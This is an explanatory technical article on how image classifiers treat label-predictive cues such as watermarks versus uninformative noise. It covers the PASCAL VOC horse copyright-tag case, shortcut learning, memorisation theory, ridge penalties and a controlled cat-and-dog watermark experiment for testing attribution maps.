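# Predictive cues and uninformative noise in neural networks: effects on training, generalisation and attribution maps

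## Cues, noise and the watermark problem

An image classifier is a program that assigns photographs to classes such as "cat" and "dog". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which learn from labelled examples instead of following rules that a programmer writes. Besides the animals, the example photographs contain backgrounds, borders and copyright marks. Some of these patterns occur mainly with one class, so a network can use them to predict the label. Others occur at random and carry no information about the label. Researchers want to know which patterns a trained network depends on, since a classifier that depends on a copyright mark will fail when the mark is missing. Many use attribution maps, which score each pixel by how much it mattered to one prediction. Researchers disagree about whether these maps can distinguish a pattern that the network learned to use from one that is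 only present in the picture.

### The horse photographs

The best-known case comes from PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs long used as a benchmark in computer vision. *Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015) compared two classifiers on the benchmark's 20 object classes. One was a deep neural network. The other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older, non-neural design that collects statistics about small patches in eight overlapping areas of the picture and feeds them to a linear classifier. On sheep, the network was far ahead, with an average precision (a measure of how well a classifier ranks images containing the object above the rest) of 74.04% against 49.58%. On horses, the two were nearly level, at 81.60% and 80.45%.

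The two classifiers' attribution maps were very different. Bach and colleagues made them with layer-wise relevance propagation, which redistributes a classifier's output step by step back to the inputs, so that the pixel scores add up approximately to the output. The neural network's high scores lay on the horse, but almost all of the Fisher vector classifier's score lay in the bottom-left corner, where a close look at the photograph revealed a copyright tag. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) made the case famous in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*. They found similar tags in about 20% of the horse images, which had gone unnoticed when the benchmark was set up.

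They also edited the tag out of a horse photograph. The Fisher vector classifier no longer classified the picture as "horse", and the high scores in the corner of its map vanished while the rest stayed the same. The neural network's prediction and map did not change. When they pasted the tag into a picture of a sports car on a green meadow, the Fisher vector classifier classified it as "horse". A cluster analysis of the Fisher vector maps for horse images found four recurring patterns: one centred on horse and rider, one on hurdles and other show-jumping scenery, and two on the tag, in portrait and in landscape format.

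This kind of behaviour is called "Clever Hans". *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) explains that Hans was a horse that seemed to understand human language but was actually responding to the questioner's facial expression, and could not answer without seeing a face.

*Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) describes the watermark case as a horse-versus-car task, but the Fisher vector model consisted of twenty separate detectors, one per class, and the car was used only for the insertion test. More important, it was the Fisher vector model that relied on the tag, not the neural network. Lapuschkin and colleagues give two reasons for the difference. The Fisher vector model keeps separate statistics for each area of the picture, which makes it easy for the model to rely on something that always appears in the same corner. The network had also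 been pretrained on ImageNet, a much larger and more varied collection whose classes include zebras and sorrel horses.

### From a highlighted mark to a learned cue

Removing and inserting the tag provided good evidence that the Fisher vector classifier relied on it. The map led the researchers to the right corner of the image. People retelling the story, though, often credit the map with the whole finding, reasoning that the model had learned the watermark because the map highlighted it. That conclusion doesn't follow from the map alone, because a watermark can receive a high score for several reasons.

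Clark and colleagues set out the candidates:

- The mark may have gone with one class in training, and the network learned to use it. This is the usual reading.
- The mark may carry no information about the class, and the network may use it only to clean up other pixels.
- The mark may be new to the network, and novelty alone may draw high scores.
- The mark may be bright and sharp-edged, and the method may give high scores to bright, sharp-edged things whatever the network learned.

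They also allow for a mixture of these, or something else. The highlighted mark exposes a shortcut only under the first reading.

The horse case did not include a second classifier trained on the same photographs with the tag spread evenly over the classes. If that classifier's maps had also highlighted the tag, the highlighting in the original map would not have been evidence of a learned association. Clark and colleagues made this comparison with 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs. They put a translucent watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats in one version of the data, on half of each class in a second, and on none in a third. Networks trained on each version gave watermarked areas far more attribution than average.

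The 2019 neural network received pictures with the same tag, but its map stayed on the horse, which suggests that the maps may have tracked something about the models. The comparison was not controlled, however. Lapuschkin and colleagues used different propagation rules for the two classifiers, and the network worked on smaller, cropped pictures in which a small line of text would be harder to make out.

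Part of the trouble is that "important" can mean two things, which Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023) distinguish in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*. A feature can be important because it influences the model's output, or because it is statistically related to the label. People who read an attribution map tend to assume the second meaning, but a feature can influence the output without being related to the label.

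### Training, testing and AUROC

A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers called weights. Training starts from random weights. A loss function measures how far the network's outputs for a batch of training images lie from the correct labels, and the gradient of the loss gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. Gradient descent then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. In its simplest form the step is

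w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w,

where w is a weight, L the loss and η the step size, or learning rate. Clark and colleagues used batches of 64 images, a learning rate of 0.005 and 100 passes through the training data. Nothing in the rule refers to what the task is about. If using the watermark lowers the loss as much as using the shape of the ears, the two are equally good as far as gradient descent goes.

A network can fit its training images yet fail on new ones, so researchers divide the data before training. In the cat and dog study, each split had 6,720 photographs for training, 1,440 for validation and 1,440 for testing, or 70, 15 and 15 percent. The study used the validation images to pick the best version of the network from the 100 passes, and the test images to give the final score. A random split protects against a network that has merely memorised its training images, but not against one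 that uses a shortcut, because the same pattern appears in every part. In PASCAL VOC, about a fifth of the horse pictures had the tag in both the training and test images, so a classifier that used the tag did well on both.

The score in that study is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that the classifier gives a random dog photograph a higher "dog" score than a random cat photograph, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

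Suppose a program gives a score of 1 to every photograph with the watermark and 0 to every photograph without it. If the watermark is on 80% of dog photographs and 20% of cat photographs, a randomly chosen dog photograph scores higher than a randomly chosen cat photograph when only the dog photograph has the mark, which happens with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The two tie with probability 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is 0.64 + 0.32/2 = 0.80, which is fairly high for a program that ignores the animal. If the watermark is on half of each class, the AUROC is 0.25 + 0.50/2 = 0.50.

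### The roles a feature can play

A feature is any part of the input that can vary, from a single pixel to a whole pattern such as a watermark. Its role depends on how the data came about, which is easier to see in a diagram with arrows from cause to effect.

A core feature is a feature that people intend a model to use for the task. If the task is to tell cats from dogs, the core features are the ears, muzzle and coat, which come from the animal itself. A watermark could also be a core feature if the task were to sort photographs by photographer.

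A predictive cue is a feature that correlates with the label in the training data but is not what the task is about. Clark and colleagues imagine a photographer who mostly takes pictures of dogs and adds a watermark to them, which gives the causal structure *watermark ← photographer → animal*. The watermark and the animal don't affect each other, but each is evidence of the other because they share a cause that the dataset does not record. This link can break if the new data contains none of the photographer's pictures, if the photographer starts photographing cats, or if the watermark is redesigned.

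Researchers call this situation confounding, but they differ on which part is the confounder. Clark and colleagues apply the term to the hidden common cause, here the photographer. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, apply it to the watermark itself. The statistical association is the same under either usage.

A confounded feature can still be useful for prediction. Clark and colleagues give the example of a genetic disposition that causes both the symptoms behind a diagnosis and visible changes in a medical scan. The scan predicts the diagnosis only through this shared cause, but because the biology is stable, the prediction may well hold in new groups of patients.

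Independent noise has no link to the label. Suppose someone tosses a coin for each photograph and adds a watermark if it lands heads. The coin alone determines the watermark (*coin → watermark*), so knowing that a photograph has one doesn't change the odds that it shows a cat or a dog.

Like uninformative noise, a suppressor is independent of the label, but it still improves predictions. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure changes with age, so a model given the patient's age can correct the reading for it and predict the disease better. The same thing can happen in a photograph where the watermark crosses the dog's ear. The brightness of a pixel there depends on both the animal and the watermark (*animal → pixel ← watermark*), so a network that detects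 the watermark can in effect subtract it and recover the ear.

When the same mark covers an empty patch of sky, there is nothing to recover and the mark is only noise. Clark and colleagues note that the watermark may cover both kinds of area in their evenly marked data. They also warn against "correcting" a network that uses a mark to recover what it covers, because the network is not taking a shortcut and the correction could reduce accuracy.

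Last, an unseen feature is absent from the training data and appears only at test time. The sketch has only one arrow: *editor → watermark in the test photograph*. The mark had no effect on the network's weights, but the network still processes the altered pixels like any others, so an unseen mark may disturb the output or the attribution map without representing any class.

The same watermark can be a predictive cue in one training dataset, noise in another and absent from a third. The test photograph is identical in all three cases, including the watermark's brightness and contrast, which together make up its salience. The differences between the roles are in the training data and the weights, so an attribution map can reveal the watermark's role only to the extent that its scores depend on the weights as well as the photograph.

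### Two meanings of "spurious"

Much of the literature calls unwanted features "spurious", but the word has two incompatible uses. In *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, You, Dai and colleagues (2025) use it for patterns that correlate with the label without being causally related to it, such as the background behind an object. In *How Spurious Features Are Memorized*, Bombari and Mondelli (2023) use it for features that are independent of the label, and they note the other usage. In their experiments, they surround each training image with random noise, and the label depends only on the image. Wilming, Budding and colleagues use the second sense when they write of "spurious suppressor variables".

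Some papers use both ideas and name them separately. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (2024) distinguishes a core feature, a spurious feature that is correlated with the label, and example-specific noise that is not. To avoid the troublesome word "spurious", we can call a feature a *predictive cue* if it is associated with the label in the training data and an *uninformative feature* if it is independent of the label.

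The difference between predictive cues and uninformative noise matters when applying one paper's results to another. Bombari and Mondelli prove, for two simplified models of neural networks, that the memorisation of spurious features weakens as performance on new data improves. This result concerns uninformative features. Applying it to predictive cues would mean treating a good test score as evidence that a classifier was not relying on a watermark, but the Fisher vector classifier relied on one and had an average precision of 80.45% on horses.

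## What training does with a predictive cue and with noise

### The first gradient step

Gradient descent treats a predictive cue and a coin-flip feature differently from the first step, and we can calculate the difference for a simple model such as logistic regression. This model gives each feature one weight and adds up the weighted features to get a score. It predicts "dog" if the score is positive and "cat" if it is negative. Let the label y be +1 for a dog and −1 for a cat, and let a feature x be +1 if the photograph has it and −1 if not. For a photograph with score s, the loss is log(1 + e^(−ys)), which is small when the score has the right sign and is far from zero.

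If every weight starts at zero, every score is zero too, and the gradient is simple:

−∂L/∂w = ½ × (average of y·x over the training photographs).

We can call this quantity the pull on the weight. The first step changes the weight by the pull times the learning rate η.

If the watermark is on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, y·x is +1 for 80% of the photographs and −1 for the other 20%. Its average is 0.6, which is also the correlation between watermark and label, so the pull is 0.30. If a coin toss decides which photographs get the watermark, y·x is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Its average over the 6,720 training photographs in the cat and dog study is then close to zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√6,720, or about 0.012. The pull therefore has a standard deviation of about 0.006, roughly one-fiftieth of the cue's pull.

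Training continues until the gradients reach zero. If the cue is the model's only feature, its weight settles near ln 4 ≈ 1.39, where the model gives a marked photograph an 80% chance of showing a dog. The weight of a single coin-flip feature settles at 0, give or take about 0.024.

### Thousands of noise features at once

A single coin-flip feature has little effect, but a photograph can contain thousands of uninformative details. With a small learning rate η, the first step lowers the training loss by about η times the sum of the squared pulls. The cue contributes 0.30² = 0.09 to that sum. A noise feature contributes 1/(4 × 6,720) on average, or about 0.000037, so about 2,400 independent noise features together lower the training loss as much as the cue in that step.

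The gain from the cue carries over to new photographs with the same watermark pattern, but the gain from the noise does not. After the first step, the watermark adds 0.30η or −0.30η to each score, and the 2,400 noise features add a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.30η. On the training photographs, this random amount shifts the score towards the correct label by 0.18η on average, because each photograph contributed to the weights. On new photographs, the average shift is zero. The model is therefore about 82% accurate on the training photographs and 70% on new ones. With the watermark alone, it would be 80% accurate on both.

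More data weakens the pull on noise features but not the pull on a cue. With four times as many photographs, the cue's pull stays at 0.30, while the typical pull on a noise feature halves. The square of the noise feature's pull falls to a quarter, so it would take about 9,700 noise features to match the cue.

Ridge regularisation adds a penalty to the loss, λ times the sum of the squared weights, which pulls every weight towards zero in proportion to its size. The penalty has no effect on the first step, when all weights are zero. In linear regression with uncorrelated features coded ±1, the final weights are the unpenalised ones divided by 1 + λ. With λ = 1, the cue's weight would fall from 0.6 to 0.3 and a typical noise weight from 0.012 to 0.006. Both shrink by the same factor, so the ratio between them is unchanged, but the squared error that the noise adds to predictions falls to a quarter.

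### The same noise, per image or per class

Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, made a similar comparison with real photographs and a neural network. They wanted a way to stop companies from training on people's pictures without permission. They added random noise to the training images of CIFAR-10, a benchmark of 32 × 32-pixel photographs in ten classes, but not to the test images. The noise changed each colour value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, too little for people to notice. In one version, every image had its own noise pattern. In the other, all images of a class shared one pattern, so the pattern identified the class.

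A ResNet-18 (a standard 18-layer image network) trained on clean images reached a test accuracy of about 95%. Adding a different noise pattern to each training image reduced this only a little. When all the images in a class shared one pattern, the network learned useful information early in training, but after about the 15th epoch (pass through the data) the noise largely prevented it from learning anything useful. Huang and colleagues found that early stopping, or using the network saved at an earlier epoch, counters this kind of noise.

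Zhu, Yu and Gao (2023), in *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples*, later trained a network on images with class-wise random noise. The trained network was 10.46% accurate on clean images, where guessing gives 10%, and 100% accurate on held-out images that carried the noise. Someone who uses held-out noisy images to decide when to stop training early will see a perfect score and keep training, so they need images without the noise to choose the best epoch.

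Such faint noise is easy to use because it is spread over the whole image. Each CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values. Zhu and colleagues tried a rule that needs no training. It multiplies the image by each of the ten noise patterns, value by value, adds up the products and chooses the class with the largest total. If each noise value is 8/255 up or down, the noise adds 3,072 × (8/255)² ≈ 3.0 to the total for its own class and roughly nothing to the others. The photograph rarely changes which total is largest, and the rule classified 49,963 of the 50,000 training images correctly. By comparison, a trained linear model gets only 46.53% right on clean CIFAR-10.

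The network also learns something from the photographs themselves. In *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?*, Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2023) trained a ResNet-18 on photographs with class-wise random noise added, and saved the network after every epoch. Its accuracy on clean images peaked early and then fell to chance. They then froze all but the last layer of each saved network and retrained that layer on 5,000 clean images. The best of these networks reached 66.79% accuracy, against 35.97% for a network whose frozen layers were random. So the early networks had learned a good deal about the objects, and later training overwrote much of it.

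The two kinds of noise have the same strength and come from the same random process, so this is good evidence that the link to the label causes the damage. But the comparison isn't perfect, because the class-wise version repeats each of ten patterns 5,000 times, while each per-image pattern occurs once. A stricter control would assign the same ten patterns to images at random.

The cue was also perfectly predictive, which is rare outside such experiments. Huang and colleagues varied the share of images with noise, using a stronger type optimised to minimise training error. When all images had class-wise noise, test accuracy was 16.42%. When 80% had it, accuracy was 87.23%, slightly better than the 84.30% the network reached when trained on only the clean 20%. If a cue is always right, the network can reduce its loss to almost nothing without learning about the objects. If there are exceptions,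 learning about the objects can reduce the loss further. In the cat and dog study, one photograph in five was such an exception.

Noise unrelated to the label can make a predictive cue more harmful. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* analyses a simple classifier whose training data contains a cue and, in one version, random features unique to each example. Without the random features, the classifier generalises well, because it can only fit the exceptions to the cue by learning the core feature. With them, it can use the cue for most examples and memorise the rest. The training loss is then so low that training no longer pushes the classifier to learn the core feature.

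Recent work has found that pretraining also matters. *When Priors Backfire* (2026) tested several optimised perturbations on CIFAR-10. With one of them, TUE, networks that started from random weights scored between 10.67% and 17.60% on clean images, while pretrained vision transformers, a newer kind of image network, stayed above 90%. *SoK* (2026), a survey with its own experiments, found that data augmentation (randomly cropping or flipping training images, for example) also lets networks keep high accuracy on clean images. These results fit the horse case, where the pretrained network did not rely on the copyright tag.

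### Predictivity and availability

Two cues can be equally reliable and still affect a network differently. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues also tested a class-wise pattern of four large coloured patches, with the same 8/255 limit as the random noise. Both patterns identified the class perfectly, but retraining the last layer recovered only 48.09% accuracy after the patches, compared with 66.79% after the random noise. A likely reason comes from *Poisons that are learned faster are more effective* (2022), which uses patches of this kind because convolutional networks seem biased towards local and low-frequency patterns and learn them quickly.

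Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separate these two properties. Predictivity is how reliably a feature indicates the label, and availability is how easily a network can extract the feature from the input. To vary them independently, they generated artificial data with two hidden features, a core feature z_c and a shortcut z_s. The label y is +1 or −1. Each hidden feature is a random number with variance 1, centred on yμ, where μ sets its predictivity:

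ρ = probability that y = sign(z).

The core feature had a predictivity of 0.9, which requires μ ≈ 1.28. The shortcut's predictivity was lower, or equal in some tests. The two features had a correlation of 0.6 within each class.

The model receives a 100-dimensional input that is the sum of two hidden features, each multiplied by an amplification factor α and spread along a random direction. A larger α makes a feature more available. "Nesting" can also change availability. A nested feature passes through a random network before it enters the input, so the model has to undo the distortion.

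The logistic regression example shows why amplification matters. If we code a feature as ±α instead of ±1, the first training step changes its weight α times as much. The feature's values are also α times as large, so its contribution to the score after that step is α² times as large. Suppose a core feature with predictivity 0.9 has the values ±1, and a watermark with predictivity 0.8 has the values ±2. After one step, the core feature contributes 0.40η to the score and the watermark contributes 1.20η, three times as much, even though the watermark is less reliable.

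To measure what a trained model uses, Hermann and colleagues evaluate it on a grid of 900 combinations of the two hidden features. With each decision ŷ coded as 0 or 1, the model's reliance on the shortcut is

reliance = (2/n) × ( |Σ ŷ·sign(z_s)| − |Σ ŷ·sign(z_c)| ).

A model that follows only the shortcut gets +1, a model that follows only the core feature gets −1, and a model that uses both equally gets 0. Some reliance on the shortcut can be perfectly reasonable, since it does carry information. They therefore compare the model with the statistically optimal classifier for the same data:

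shortcut bias = reliance of the model − reliance of the optimal classifier.

The optimal classifier gives a shortcut with a predictivity of 0.85 about 40% of the weight of the core feature. At a predictivity of about 0.78, the optimal weight is zero. The shortcut is still clearly associated with the label at that point, but it adds no information about the label beyond what the core feature provides.

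Hermann and colleagues found that when a core feature and a shortcut were equally predictive, networks preferred whichever was more available. With a large enough difference in availability, they preferred the shortcut even when it was less predictive. Deeper networks had a larger bias towards the shortcut. In a test with equally predictive features and the shortcut amplified 32 times as much as the core feature, networks with the nonlinear functions ReLU and tanh were more biased than a linear network of the same size. Linear models can correct their early preference with further training, and they came out nearly unbiased. A single nonlinear hidden layer was enough to create a bias. Hermann and colleagues also proved, for very wide two-layer networks and with some approximations, that ReLU networks have this bias and linear networks do not.

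They then represented the two features as a circle and a square, placed at random in a 224 × 224-pixel image and coloured according to the features' values. Making a shape larger made its feature more available. A ResNet-18 relied more on the circle as the circle grew relative to the square. At an availability ratio of four, the network was biased towards the circle even when the circle was less predictive than the square.

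A watermark's size and contrast may therefore raise its attribution scores both directly and by making the mark easier to learn.

### Why shortcuts come first

A 2026 analysis connects availability to the speed of learning. It uses the neural tangent kernel, a table of how much a small training step on one example changes the network's output for another. In an extremely wide network, this table stays almost constant during training, so we can split the outputs into independent patterns (eigenfunctions), each with an eigenvalue λ. The unlearned part of each pattern is proportional to e^(−ηλt), where η is the learning rate and t is the training time, so the network learns patterns with large eigenvalues first.

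Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, work this out for a linear network and data that falls into clusters. In the simplest case, where the cluster centres are at right angles to each other, a cluster that holds a share π of the data, with its centre at distance m from the origin, has

eigenvalue = V + πm² and final weight = πm / (V + πm²),

where V is the average variance within the clusters. Suppose 80% of the photographs agree with the watermark and form two clusters of 40% each, while the exceptions form two clusters of 10% each. With m = 1, the formulas give:

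| Variance V | Eigenvalue, 40% cluster | Eigenvalue, 10% cluster | Final weight, 40% cluster | Final weight, 10% cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.41 | 0.11 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 1.40 | 1.10 | 0.29 | 0.09 |

If the photographs in each cluster are nearly identical, the network learns the large clusters almost four times as fast as the small ones, but the small ones catch up and end with nearly the same weight. If the photographs vary a lot, the large clusters still have about three times the weight of the small ones after training. Real photographs vary a lot, so longer training alone would not remove the imbalance.

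The two papers use different standards for bias, so this result need not conflict with the finding that linear models are nearly unbiased. In Lim and colleagues' model, the final weights give the best linear fit to the training data. Hermann and colleagues would give such a model a bias of about zero, because they count only reliance beyond the optimum. This holds even if the model relies heavily on a cue, as long as that is the best strategy for its training data.

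Lim and colleagues also measured availability in real image data, as the match between a set of labels and the kernel's top eigenfunctions. They used Waterbirds, in which 95% of the training pictures of waterbirds have a water background, and CelebA, in which most of the blond people are women. For a pretrained ResNet-18, the shortcut labels had higher availability than the true labels. In a set of handwritten digits with a patch in the corner, availability rose as the patch grew from 1 × 1 to 7 × 7 pixels. However, they identified the shortcut labels from the network's own predictions, so it is less surprising that these labels were easy for the network. They also note that the measure can miss a shortcut when a stronger one dominates the true labels.

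In these cases networks learn the shortcut quickly, whereas in the experiments with class-wise random noise they learned the useful features first. The difference is probably due to availability, since a background fills much of the picture while the noise is faint and fine-grained. Early stopping can protect a network from a cue only if the network learns the core feature first.

### How a network memorises noise

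A network can use noise that differs from one photograph to the next to identify individual photographs and memorise their labels, but it cannot do this with a watermark that looks the same wherever it appears. In their 2023 paper, Bombari and Mondelli calculate how much of this memorisation occurs in models that fit their training data exactly.

Take one training photograph with label g. Train one model on the full dataset and another on everything except this photograph. Now keep the photograph's noise, replace its core feature with an unrelated one, and show the result to both models. The outputs are related as follows:

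output with the photograph = output without it + γ × (g − prediction without it).

The last bracket, the stability term, is the error that the second model makes on the original photograph, which is also the amount by which training on the photograph has to change the prediction. The factor γ, the feature alignment, measures how similar the altered photograph is to the original in the model's features. Suppose the label is 1 and the second model, which never saw the photograph, predicts 0.4. Training on the photograph raises the prediction by 0.6. If γ is 0.2, the noise by itself then moves the output 0.12 towards the correct label, although it is unrelated to that label.

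Averaging over photographs gives an upper limit on memorisation:

Cov(output from the noise, label) ≤ γ × √R × √Var(g),

where R is the mean squared error on new data. For equally common labels of +1 and −1, the variance of the label is 1. With γ = 0.2 and an error of 0.25, the limit is 0.10. If more training data lowers the error to 0.04, the limit falls to 0.04.

The alignment γ depends on α, here the fraction of the input that is noise, and on the network's activation function, the nonlinear function each unit applies. Bombari and Mondelli derive an exact formula for γ in one of their two theoretical models, the neural tangent kernel. The formula gives γ = α² for one activation function they tested and γ = α⁸ for another. If half the input is noise, γ is 0.25 for the first function and about 0.004 for the second. In both models γ stays above zero, so some memorisation remains as long as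 the model makes errors on new data.

The prediction was tested by showing models trained on the noise-bordered images only a border from the training set. With more training images, accuracy on normal test images rose and accuracy from the borders alone fell. The same happened in fully connected networks, convolutional networks and ResNets, which the theory does not strictly cover.

### How much of a cue ridge regression keeps

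The limit on memorisation applies to noise but not to cues. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, study linear regression where the label depends only on the core feature and the cue is correlated with that feature. In their example, a boat on a blue background, they keep the background, replace the boat with an unrelated object such as a truck, and measure the covariance C between the model's output and the original label, "boat". If the model ignores the background, C is zero.

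Without a penalty, and with more training examples than features, the expected value of C is zero. Linear regression gives the cue no credit for information that the core feature already provides. A ridge penalty changes this. Suppose there is one core feature and one cue, each with variance 1, and their correlation is 0.6. The label equals the core feature plus random error. With unlimited data, the weights are:

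| Penalty λ | Weight of core feature | Weight of cue | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.87 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

The penalty is on squared weights, so splitting the weight between two correlated features incurs a smaller penalty than putting a large weight on one. The cue's weight grows until λ reaches 0.8 and then shrinks along with the other weights. Its ratio to the core feature's weight keeps rising, however, and approaches 0.6 as the penalty becomes very large. The ratio is also 0.6 after the first step of gradient descent, which updates each weight according to its feature's own correlation with the label, regardless of the overlap between features.

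A penalty is useful only when data are limited, because random errors in the labels then distort the weights. A small penalty reduces the resulting test error by an amount roughly proportional to λ. The error that the penalty introduces grows only with λ², so some penalty is better than none. Bombari and Mondelli prove that the penalty with the lowest test loss lies in the range where C is positive and still rising. The proof assumes, among other things, a linear relation between core feature and label, and many more training examples than features.

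The test loss in this result is measured on data with the same correlation as the training data, where blue backgrounds help to identify boats. Tuning the penalty on such data will not remove the model's reliance on the background. In an experiment with CIFAR-10 boats and trucks, Bombari and Mondelli altered the backgrounds to make them easier or harder to learn. When the backgrounds were easier, the model relied on them more and had a lower test loss. When the background and the object are independent, relying on the background makes predictions worse.

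Setting the penalty to zero does not solve the problem for large networks. In a two-layer network with far more weights than training examples, C remained well above zero with almost no penalty. The proposed explanation comes from a "random features" model, a two-layer network that trains only its second layer. If such a network is wide enough, it makes nearly the same predictions as linear regression with a ridge penalty, even when its own penalty is zero. The size of this built-in penalty depends on the activation function. With 2,000 examples and 800 input values, it is about 0.05 for tanh, enough to make the network rely clearly on the cue. For an activation function closer to linear, it is about 0.005, and C is close to zero.

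### Noise that acts as a penalty

Uninformative features can also create a ridge penalty. Suppose a dataset has n examples, and we add q columns of random noise, each with variance λ/q. If there are now more columns than examples, many sets of weights fit the data exactly, and minimum-norm regression chooses the set with the smallest sum of squares. Let X be the original data and N the noise. The weights on the original columns are

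Xᵀ(XXᵀ + NNᵀ)⁻¹y.

Each diagonal entry of NNᵀ is a sum of q squared noise values and approaches λ as q grows. Each off-diagonal entry is a sum of products of unrelated noise values and approaches zero. NNᵀ therefore approaches λ times the identity matrix, so the expression approaches the formula for ridge regression with penalty λ. *Getting Better from Worse* (2020) proves this result. *Asymptotics of Ridge (less) Regression under General Source Condition* (2020) shows that adding many noise features and tuning their variance can match the performance of the best ridge penalty. *Benign Overfitting in Economic Forecasting via Noise Regularization* (2023) finds that a finite amount of noise distorts the weights slightly less than the corresponding ridge penalty.

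Noise can improve predictions without containing any information, but only if there are enough noise features, their variance is suitable, and the method picks the smallest weights. The 2,400 coin flips in the logistic regression example only did harm. Uninformative features may also sometimes make a model rely more on a correlated cue, if added noise acts as a ridge penalty and a small ridge penalty shifts weight from the core feature to the cue. This follows from combining the formulas and has not been shown here by experiment.

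### Uninformative columns in tables

Tabular data, such as medical records or loan applications, often contains many columns unrelated to the label. *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?* (2022) compared neural networks with decision trees, which predict by splitting the data on one column at a time. Uninformative columns harmed the networks' performance more than the trees'. Removing them narrowed the trees' lead over simple fully connected networks, and adding more widened it.

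*Back To The Roots* (2023), a study of anomaly detection in particle physics, discusses an explanation, based on rotation, for why decision trees handle useless columns better than neural networks. If we replace the columns with random mixtures of them, a fully connected network should do about as well as before, because its first layer mixes the columns anyway. A decision tree should do much worse, because it depends on each column having its own meaning. When the columns do have their own meaning, the tree can skip a useless one, while the network has to learn from the data which combinations of columns to ignore.

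Pretraining appears to reduce this weakness. TabPFN is a transformer pretrained on millions of artificial tables, some with unimportant columns. It makes predictions for a new table by taking the labelled rows as context, without changing its weights. In *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning*, Hu and Ghelichi (2026) tested it on artificial tables with 1,500 rows and two informative columns. Its AUROC was 0.974 with six noise columns, and it stayed high and stable when they increased the total number of columns from 4 to 512 by adding noise. In every reported test, the two informative columns also received the most attention, the internal weighting a transformer gives to each part of its input.

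These tables were easy in one respect, since two strong features carried all the information about the label. Databases with several linked tables are harder, because many systems use an encoder to summarise the linked tables before the main model makes a prediction. *Why Tabular Foundation Models Excel on Relational Data They Have Never Seen* (2026) cites an analysis by Xu and colleagues indicating that an encoder designed for all datasets cannot generally filter out uninformative columns. A column that is irrelevant to one label may be essential for another. The paper also proves that giving the encoder nearby labels does not reliably fix this, because those labels alone may not identify the useless columns.

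## Building the comparison and checking what the model relies on

The two kinds of noise in Huang and colleagues' study differed in more than their link to the label. Clark and colleagues designed a stricter comparison, in which the same pattern appears equally often whether or not it predicts the class. They ran it once with a watermark, which covers part of a photograph, and once with lightness, which affects every pixel.

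### Three versions of the same photographs

The watermark study starts with 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs from Kaggle, a website that hosts public datasets. The procedure is:

1. Resize every photograph to 128 × 128 pixels and rescale each colour channel to run from 0 (darkest) to 1 (brightest).
2. Make the three versions of the collection: confounded (a watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats), balanced (on half of each class) and no-watermark.
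3. Divide the photographs at random into training, validation and test sets, and do this five times.
4. For each split and each version, train five networks from different random starting weights. From each training run, keep the epoch with the best validation AUROC.
5. Test every network on the test photographs of all three versions.

This gives 25 fairly small convolutional networks per setting, none of them pretrained. Clark and colleagues ran the experiment with the watermark in a fixed position, centred near the top of the photograph, and again with a random position for each photograph. They also repeated the fixed-position experiment with inverted colour values, so that 0 stood for the brightest colour and 1 for the darkest.

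The watermark is a Q-shaped logo with a line of text. It covers 1,983 pixels, or about 12% of the picture. A pixel with value x becomes

x′ = 1 − m(1 − x),

where m is between 0.2 and 0.4 on the logo and text, and 1 everywhere else. With m = 0.2, a black pixel (0) becomes 0.8, a mid-grey one (0.5) becomes 0.9, and a white one stays at 1. The mark brightens whatever is under it and reduces the contrast there to between 20% and 40% of the original, but the covered part of the picture remains faintly visible.

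### What the controls are for

The confounded and balanced versions each contain 4,800 photographs with the watermark, so only the mark's relation to the label differs. The marked photographs show 3,840 dogs and 960 cats in the confounded version, and 2,400 of each in the balanced version. If the balanced version had contained fewer marks, any difference between the two settings could have been due to the model being less familiar with the mark. Comparing the balanced version with the no-watermark version shows the effect of training on marked pictures at all.

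Within each split, the three versions use the same training and test photographs. If each version had used a separate collection, one test set might have contained easier animals than another. Because every network is tested on all three versions, separate collections might also have let some test photographs appear in a network's training data, which would have raised its score.

For the attribution maps, Clark and colleagues also prepared every test photograph both with and without the mark, giving 1,440 pairs per split. In the confounded test set, about 80% of the marked photographs show dogs and 80% of the unmarked ones show cats, so in an unpaired comparison, differences between the classes would look like an effect of the watermark. The image statistics of the two classes do differ. A simple edge-detection filter, which involves no trained model, gave different results for cats and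 dogs in the watermark area even when both had the same mark.

The balanced watermark can also act as a suppressor, as in the earlier example of the dog's ear. A network that detects the mark can in principle recover the original pixel:

x = 1 − (1 − x′)/m.

A high attribution score on a balanced watermark may therefore correctly show that the network uses the mark. The score is misleading only if someone takes it as a sign that the mark predicts the class. To get noise without suppression, an experimenter could put the mark only on background areas or on a border outside the photograph.

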